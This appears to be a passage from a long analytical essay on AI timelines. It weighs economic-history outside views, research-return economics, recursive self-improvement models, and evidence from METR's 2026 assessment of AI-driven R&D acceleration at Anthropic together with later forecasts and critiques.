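Another outside view uses economic history. If transformative AI would speed up growth as much as the industrial revolution did, the timing of earlier accelerations might suggest when to expect the next one.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they lived by farming. With industry, the doubling time is approaching 6.3 years. Each of these two shifts makes growth roughly 150 to 250 times faster, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to between one and three weeks.

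To estimate when the next mode will begin, Hanson assumed that the current one, industry, will last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode. If we count doublings of total world output, industry has already had more than either hunting or farming, and the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If we count doublings of each mode's own contribution, the dates are 2067 and 2075. Comparing industry with the much older growth of animal brains gives 2072 or 2120, depending on which doublings we count. A rival model with four modes gives dates between 1963 and 2162.

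Hanson also checked what the preferred model would have predicted from data up to 1900. It would have got the doubling time of the industrial mode almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but would have put the date when that mode became dominant around 2060 instead of 2020. The model was therefore much better at predicting the speed of growth than its timing. More recent data fit even the predicted speed less well. Growth should have been speeding up, but world output took about 19 years to double up to 2019, compared with the 15 years Hanson reported.

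In a study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman modelled history as one continuous acceleration, in which a larger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. Growth of this kind makes output infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 years.

Roodman's data began in 10,000 BCE, when about four million people produced roughly $400 each a year. The model included random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and wars. Roodman ran it thousands of times from 2019, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Nobody expects infinite output, but the date could mark the point by which something has to change drastically.

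That range covers only the uncertainty within the model, and there are good reasons to doubt the model itself. Roodman tested it by predicting each data point from the earlier ones. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than in almost all of the simulations, and all four data points since 1990 were lower than the model predicted. If growth no longer follows the model's curve, the 2047 date means little.

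A similar curve for human population has just proved wrong. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot projected that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They probably chose the day as a joke, but the curve had fitted the past well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko fitted newer data and found that the growth which began around 1700 would approach infinity around 2030 if it continued. Yet this centuries-old pattern ended within a decade of *Doomsday*. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, mainly because women in most of the world are having fewer children.

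Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* contrasts Roodman's reading, in which modern growth is the latest stretch of a continuous acceleration, with Hanson's, in which it is a separate mode. The steady growth of recent decades is evidence against a continuous acceleration, but if growth comes in modes, we would expect it to stay steady until the next jump.

Neither reading shows that AI will cause the next acceleration. Population growth used to drive the process, since more output fed more people, who had more ideas. That link broke when richer families stopped having more children. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains how AI could restore it. If machines can do the work of people, more output buys more machines, which produce more output. But the date of the acceleration then depends on when such machines arrive, which is the date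 we were trying to estimate. Growth history is better evidence that a sudden acceleration is possible than of when it will happen.

### The cost of ignoring the evidence

In 2022 Epoch AI compared several models of when transformative AI or AGI would arrive. Davidson's priors and a model built on Hanson's modes both gave about a 20% chance of arrival by 2100. Their medians were after 2100, about half a century later than the Bio Anchors median. Epoch AI's staff gave 47% of their combined weight to outside-view models of this kind.

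That would be hard to defend now. The outside view is most useful when we know little about how a project is going, and Davidson said it would be silly to use it for the next iPhone if Apple had already announced the release date. Nobody has announced a date for AGI, but the person in isolation since 1956 has missed a lot, including AI agents that can finish a working week's worth of programming. Davidson's clocks would give the same reading for 2026 with or without those agents, as long as the number of researchers and the amount of compute were the same.

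In 2021 this missing evidence pointed towards a later date. AI systems were so far from AGI that Davidson thought we might be able to rule out AGI in the next few years. Assuming none by 2025 cut the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. By 2026 most of the missing evidence points towards an earlier date.

The method can still provide a starting point. The researcher clock gives a 5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach an even chance, a forecaster needs evidence 19 times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it is further away. Suppose agents able to do a week's programming would almost certainly exist by now if AGI were that close. If they had a one in five chance of existing even with AGI further away, their existence would raise the odds to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%. If that chance were only one in twenty, the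 odds would rise to 20 to 19, or about 51%.

Two people who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree about the date because one of them thinks such agents could easily have appeared decades before AGI, as champion-level chess programs did. The calculation also limits how much a forecaster can add for further signs of progress. High scores on other programming tests mostly repeat the same evidence, and growth in the number of researchers is already counted in the 5%.

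## How much does extra research effort bring the date forward?

Davidson's researcher clock measures how much effort has gone into AI, but not how much faster the work goes when more people join. Economists have a formula for that. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

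dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, which in AI research usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ determines how much faster research goes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 for research across the whole economy, which means that doubling the researchers makes progress 1.7 times as fast. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software, where the same doubling makes progress 1.3 times as fast.

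The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Suppose φ is 0.5 and A has risen a hundredfold. The same number of researchers adds ten times as much to A each year as at the start, but A is a hundred times larger, so its percentage growth is a tenth of what it was. Whenever φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. This is what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find.

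The two exponents combine into the return to research effort:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

If the number of researchers grows steadily, A eventually doubles r times for every doubling of researchers.

### Chips, and the economy as a whole

The best-known evidence that φ is below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law continued because the industry kept hiring more researchers. They also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every other industry, product and group of firms they examined.

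Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After about 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is unsurprising that this took more people. The objection is to treating a constant percentage as the normal rate of progress, and does not affect the data. The same data imply a very high return. The number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times while density doubled 25 times, so r is about 6.

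The return is much lower for the economy as a whole. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues' method gives about 0.32. At a return of 0.32, doubling all American research would eventually raise productivity by only about a quarter.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho reanalysed these figures in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. Few people would conclude that, but the data are too limited to exclude it. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and φ separately. The same difficulty arises in AI, where the number of researchers, the amount of compute and the quality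 of algorithms have all risen together.

### Returns in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. They measured effort by the number of tests and converted gains in playing strength into the extra computing power that would have produced them. For the other kinds of software, they measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject.

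| Software | Return (r) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Most of these returns are several times the return for the whole economy, but all except the one for chess are based on a single average rate of improvement. For frontier AI, Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the paper's parameter estimates "very loose". They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would make the return 2.1.

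Dividing one growth rate by another can also give a very inaccurate estimate. For Stockfish it gives a return of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full data. In addition, people join a field because it is making progress, so a rise in both researchers and results is not enough to show how much the researchers contributed.

Many estimates measure research effort only by the number of researchers, although researchers also need computers for their experiments. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much this matters. Algorithmic efficiency at a leading laboratory grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year (threefold), the number of researchers at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold). If researchers are credited with all the progress, the return to research effort is 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. If compute accounts for two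 thirds of research effort, the return to people and compute together is about 0.96, and the return to people alone is a third of that, 0.32. Doubling the number of researchers would then eventually make algorithms 1.25 times as efficient as otherwise, instead of about 2.5 times.

### What would doubling the researchers do?

Suppose a goal is ten years away at the current pace, and half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute. Suppose also that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers and experimental compute. If only the number of researchers doubles, algorithms improve 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as fast. Total progress is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.41, or 1.21, times as fast, and reaching the goal takes 8.3 years instead of ten.

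The assumption that algorithms supply half of progress is reasonable. In Cunningham and colleagues' figures, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, so algorithms account for a little over 40% of the growth in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, algorithms account for about 60%.

The share that depends on researchers is less certain. A company that spends its money well will divide it between inputs according to how much each adds, so we can roughly estimate the share from its budget. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the share is one third instead of one half, reaching the goal takes 8.8 years.

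The wait also depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If they can do so completely, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully, the wait falls to eight years. If every new idea needs a large experiment and the computers are already fully booked, extra researchers only lengthen the queue for them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but their two models gave conflicting results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

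| Assumption about algorithmic research | Speed of total progress after doubling researchers | Ten-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can fully replace compute | 1.25 times | 8.0 years |
| Researchers and compute matter equally | 1.21 times | 8.3 years |
| Researchers account for a third | 1.13 times | 8.8 years |
| Equal shares, but much duplicated work (λ = 0.4) | 1.07 times | 9.3 years |
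| Compute is a strict bottleneck | No change | 10 years |

Doubling both experimental compute and the number of researchers would cut the wait to 6.7 years if no work were duplicated. Attention that brings in money for computers may therefore shorten the wait more than attention that only brings in people. The table also assumes that new researchers are as good as existing ones. If the most able people joined the field first, doubling the headcount less than doubles the effort.

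### Diminishing returns

These calculations leave out φ. They assume that algorithms keep improving 1.41 times as fast for the whole period, even though a larger group uses up the easier ideas sooner. How much this matters depends on how fast the field would have grown anyway.

φ does not affect the proportion of time that extra researchers save, provided the field would otherwise have stayed the same size and progress depends only on the number of researchers. Under the formula, the wait for any given level of A is proportional to 1/L^λ. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers cuts a wait of ten years to about six, and a wait of a hundred years to about sixty. A lower φ makes the original wait longer, but doubling still removes about 40% of it.

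Frontier AI companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year. If a company that triples its staff every year doubles it today, it has the staff it would otherwise have had seven and a half months later. The doubling can bring the date forward by at most that much, because by then the company would have had those people anyway, along with more compute.

The actual saving would be smaller still. With a return of 1 and equal shares for researchers and compute, the doubling eventually makes algorithms 1.41 times as efficient as they would have been. If algorithmic efficiency and training compute both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so an extra factor of 1.41 saves only about two months, compared with about twenty in the simple calculation.

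No company could keep growing this fast for ten years, since one with 5,000 employees would end up with 295 million. Once growth slows, doubling the research effort saves more time. The estimate of two months is therefore too low for a goal that is ten years away, but twenty months is probably too high.

In this model, continued growth matters much more than a single burst of hiring. Suppose research effort of every kind, including experimental compute, has been tripling each year and then stops growing. With a return of 1 and a λ of 0.4, algorithmic progress that would have taken five years with continued growth takes about 18 years instead. A loss of investor interest could therefore delay a distant goal by many years, even if nobody left the field.

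### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked AI researchers to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed if one input had been scarcer over the past decade.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the effort on the size and availability of training datasets | 50% |
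| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall fivefold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

The respondents thought halving the number of researchers would remove 25% of progress, compared with about 15% in the worked example. If their answer also applied in the other direction, doubling the number of researchers would make progress a third faster and shorten a ten-year wait to seven and a half years.

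The 25% and the 60% are not directly comparable, because computing ends up four times as expensive as it really was in the hardware question, while the researcher question only halves the number of researchers. A fourfold cut in researchers would presumably have given a figure above 25%.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with the formula for effective compute. If algorithms and hardware contributed separately to progress, halving the growth of both would remove at most half of it, but the median losses add up to 110%. One explanation is that the two depend on each other, so slower hardware progress would also have held back algorithms. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls this plausible, because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates and better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

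Another explanation is that some respondents misread the questions. Grace and colleagues suspected this when they repeated the questions in 2023, because so many people answered 0% or 100%. Respondents again rated cheaper computing as the most important input, and researcher effort and progress in algorithms as the least important, though they thought every input had contributed substantially. These are opinions about a hypothetical past, which the respondents had no special way to check. But they match the worked example in implying that halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress by much less than half.

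### Does rapid growth make success more likely now?

Attention might matter for another reason, even if nobody knows how much effort superintelligence requires. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that the chance of success is unusually high while inputs are growing unusually fast. The compute that developers use for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. Each year, developers therefore cover much more of the range of effort that superintelligence might require, so they have a greater chance of reaching the amount it does require.

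Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the training compute needed falls within each of the next eight orders of magnitude. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, developers cover about two thirds of an order of magnitude annually, so each year adds about 6.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If compute only doubled every two years, each year would add 1.5 points. With five years of fast growth followed by five years of slow growth, the chance of success would be 33% in the first five years and 7.5% in the next five.

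Once growth slows, success becomes much less likely in any one year. If the first five years pass without success, the chance of success in the sixth year is about 2%. Shulman's argument therefore supports both a high probability in the next few years and a long tail after that, as does Davidson's compute clock.

The argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and original thinking may not be. Most people who enter a booming field scale up the methods that made it boom, apply them to new problems or test variations of them. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 researchers, but the number pursuing fundamentally different ideas rises only from 200 to 400. If the missing piece is a new idea about how intelligence works, the relevant effort has doubled while the field has grown tenfold.

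Some of that thinking may also have to happen in sequence, because people cannot start on one idea until they have understood the one before it. If four years of a ten-year path are spent on such steps, even an unlimited number of researchers would need at least four years. In the formula, this kind of work has a λ close to zero.

The history of Stockfish gives this reply some support. The program improved gradually through a huge number of small tests, then jumped suddenly in 2020 when developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the number of tests. But neural networks were already well known, and the developers only had to adapt them. A large field may be better than a small one at finding uses for existing ideas.

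Shulman answers that, with enough compute, developers could find the missing ideas by running a vast simulation of evolution. But designing a simulation in which anything interesting evolves might itself take original ideas, and evolution needs a great many generations, which must run one after another.

Recent progress is stronger evidence against the reply than these hypothetical cases. Developers mostly enlarged and refined known methods to produce agents that can finish a week's programming, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The reply is stronger for superintelligence, which might still require an idea that nobody has had. A forecaster who expects it to require such an idea should put less probability on the current years of rapid growth and more on the decades after them.

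## How does the estimate change when AI does the research?

Extra human researchers bring the date forward only modestly, partly because companies have to find, train and pay each one. But a company can copy an AI system that can do research, and each improvement in AI also improves the workforce that will make the next one. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could make superintelligence arrive much sooner than we would expect from trends in hiring and chips, but it could also make little difference if something other than research labour is holding progress back.

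### Machines that join the field

The loop had a mathematical model long before anyone could test it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described it with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both c and x start at 1. R is the amount spent on machine researchers each year. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would double x every four years, which was roughly the pace in 1985.

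Once machines have doubled the size of the research community, computing power per dollar doubles every two years instead of four. As computing gets cheaper, the same money runs more machine researchers, who shorten the doubling time again. As in Roodman's model of economic growth, computing power per dollar becomes infinite within a finite time.

How long that takes depends only weakly on the budget. If R is 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. In that case, c becomes infinite after 4.6 years, compared with 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold adds only 17 years because falling prices soon make up for the smaller budget, which doesn't happen in a field that relies on human researchers.

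Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of these machines, enough to match the whole community, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 gives an R of 0.1, so c would become infinite around 2036. The machines would also need the right software, which Solomonoff thought depended on a general theory of problem solving that might take one to fifty years to develop. He complained that too few people were working on such a theory because industry was luring graduate students away.

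He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop working, not as a prediction. He expected the community's capacity to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

The weakest assumption in Solomonoff's equations is that ideas never get harder to find. Twice as many researchers always produce twice the percentage growth, however much has already been discovered. With diminishing returns, progress might not accelerate at all. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of their algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes longer than the last if the return to research effort, r, is below 1, and less time if r is above 1, because the larger workforce then more than makes up for the harder ideas.

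Ho and Whitfill give two estimates of the return, and progress would speed up if it is 1.3 but slow down if it is 0.32. With a λ of 0.5, each doubling would take about 8% less time than the one before at the higher return, and about twice as long at the lower one. At the lower return, progress would nearly stop without more chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for outsiders to look for the feedback loop directly. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

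Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

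When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is more informative. Which explanation is right matters because a speed-up of 1.4 requires far less help from AI than one of 1.9.

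A faster pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off leap and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that much harder to argue, but the faster period still covers only a year and a few models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought that other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training by itself, so most of its effect must have come from helping people work faster. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would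 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The 80% figure is therefore the judgment of a few well-informed people rather than a published result, though none of this is a reason to think METR's conclusion is wrong.

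The exact figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An estimate that could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 is too imprecise to show whether a company has exceeded a factor of 2.

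### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers the size of this speedup, called the labour uplift, from METR's result.

Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If each had contributed one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three from algorithms, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had originally contributed two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

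Algorithmic research also needs experimental compute. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra's range for the labour uplift is therefore four to nine.

Diminishing returns push this higher. At the old pace, new staff and chips arrived fast enough to compensate for ideas getting harder to find. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as quickly, while the company hires at about the same rate as before. AI has to make up the difference, and contribute more every month just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift might need to be about ten, though it could be substantially more or less.

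A tenfold uplift helps research far more than ten times the staff would. Cotra compares it to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people. One person working ten times as fast avoids the duplication and explaining that come with splitting the work among ten people.

Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. The company's code provides separate evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions. AI-written programs can easily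 be longer than necessary, so lines of code are a poor measure of work done.

### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Programmers and coding agents write experiments, and chips run them, so a shortage of coding labor or chips limits how many experiments a company can complete. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. These lessons improve its algorithms, with diminishing returns, and better algorithms combine with growing training compute to raise effective compute. A model trained with more effective compute is better at coding and has better research taste, which speeds up further research. The simulated company eventually automates all its coding, then all its research, and later develops top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence.

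The forecasters enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity and run the model many times. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that the speed-up due to AI was 1.7. (80% of the extra 0.9 in the index's growth is about 0.7.) That was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had thought too fast. Others had also expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

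The forecasters responded by trying several simpler methods alongside the model. The table gives the dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
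| Extend the growing uplift from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The group used these methods and METR's report to make its November forecasts. It expected a superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

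Nearly all the methods use data from the same company over the same year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The February date may also be unreliable. The model's probability for what the forecasters now believe has happened was below 4%, so the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The forecasters looked for the model's error but could not reach a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

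Those two figures show why the dates are so early. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is equivalent to doubling every year. If the target is six years away at the old pace, it is three and a half years away at a steady 1.7 times that pace, and only 1.8 years away if the pace also keeps doubling every year. With a starting speed-up of 1.3, those times are 4.6 and 2.1 years. Whether the acceleration compounds therefore matters more than how large it is today, and a single year of noisy data is much weaker evidence about compounding than about the current speed.

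Cotra reaches a similar conclusion more simply, writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A toy model by Tom Davidson also gives about a year, but it assumes that better software alone can keep the loop accelerating, which requires a return above 1. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

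### Experimental compute

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but changed position in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). One reason was that METR said training compute had not grown unusually fast, but did not rule out that experimental compute had. Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute stayed on trend.

Tadepalli thinks it almost certainly did not. When researchers become more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company gives them more chips. If AI had made Anthropic's staff much faster, it would have been strange for the company not to increase their computing budget.

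The size of this effect depends on how labour and compute combine. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Twice the usual experimental compute then makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That fits a case in which algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress:

overall speed = 1/3 + 2/3 × (labour uplift)^0.55 × (experimental compute relative to trend)^0.45

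We can turn this around and ask what labour uplift would explain each of METR's figures.

| Overall speed-up | Uplift needed, experimental compute on trend | Uplift needed, experimental compute at twice the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| 1.9 (METR's main figure) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The formula ignores the extra uplift needed to overcome diminishing returns, so the true requirements are higher. It also assumes that nothing else changed. Even with these simplifications, the public data are consistent with an uplift of either 11 or 1.3, depending on which index figure is right and how many chips Anthropic's researchers had. METR saw more than the public did and may be able to rule out some of these cases.

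In a follow-up article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experimental compute rose in step with AI uplift. AI may still have caused the whole acceleration, if the company bought the chips only after AI had made its researchers more productive. But the need for more chips changes the forecast. A company can copy an AI researcher almost for free, while extra chips require money, factories and electricity. If each gain in uplift has its full effect only when more chips arrive with it, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can run no faster than investors and suppliers allow.

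### Can researchers judge their own speed?

The reported twelvefold uplift came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli, who had relied on them in the earlier article, now thinks even a sevenfold uplift is implausible.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift in productivity strictly. It means the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding.

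Tadepalli calculates that, by this standard, a sevenfold uplift would mean Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers, or give up 91% of its experimental compute, than lose frontier AI. The 98% figure follows if a speedup is worth its square in headcount, so that one researcher working seven times as fast replaces about 49. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

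When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10 to 12% faster. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be only a little higher.

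The comparison is not quite fair to the higher figures. GPT-5.2 was already a useful programming assistant, and the answers measure only the advantage of newer models over it. OpenAI's researchers also work at a different company with different models. But GPT-5.2's own benefit would have to be very large to raise 1.3 to 12, and people probably answer more carefully when they have to name something they would give up.

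There are other reasons to distrust self-reports. In a trial that METR (2025) ran with experienced software developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Later models are far better than the early-2025 tools used in the trial, so the result is a poor guide to how useful AI is now. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up at all. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Evidently, people spend some of the time they save on work they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

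Reviewing METR's report took Tadepalli eight hours with AI and would probably have taken a working week without it, a fivefold speed-up. But few of Tadepalli's other tasks sped up that much, and a researcher who remembers the most impressive cases and reports them as typical will greatly overestimate the overall speed-up. The overall speed-up is also limited by the work that AI doesn't make faster. If that work takes up a quarter of a researcher's time, the overall speed-up cannot exceed fourfold, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. For a twelvefold speed-up, it can take up no more than a twelfth of the original working week.

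### Google DeepMind's recovery

If AI were already doubling the pace of research, one might expect to see that speedup at every leading company. Tadepalli thinks Google DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

In the spring of 2026, DeepMind's public models were well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many observers, including Tadepalli, no longer considered it a serious competitor. By November its newest models were competitive again. Tadepalli also argues that if better internal AI were the main source of progress, the company with the weakest internal AI should have fallen further behind. The gap might still exist between unreleased models, and catching up is usually easier than leading because others have already shown what works. But the recovery suggests that a company can gain ground without the acceleration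 that METR described.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most general objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks. The AI Futures Model treats top-expert-dominating AI as the next milestone after a superhuman AI researcher, so any evidence that AI research is speeding up also moves the estimated date of the later milestone forward. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubt that it would then quickly master everything else.

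They think that a superhuman researcher would run short of data from fields outside AI. It could try a new training method in an afternoon and see whether a score went up. But to become better than the best surgeons or diplomats, it might need records that nobody has collected, or have to wait months or years to find out whether a decision was good. Adding more researchers would not shorten the wait for a patient to recover. Many of these skills are also hard to score automatically, and AI has improved fastest where scoring is easy.

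The usual reply is that learning from little data is itself an AI research problem. People become good surgeons after a few thousand operations, so some learning method can work with that much experience. A large workforce of superhuman AI researchers might find an equally efficient method, and could build simulations for skills that are hard to practise. This is plausible, but no experiment has yet shown it. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck generally plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

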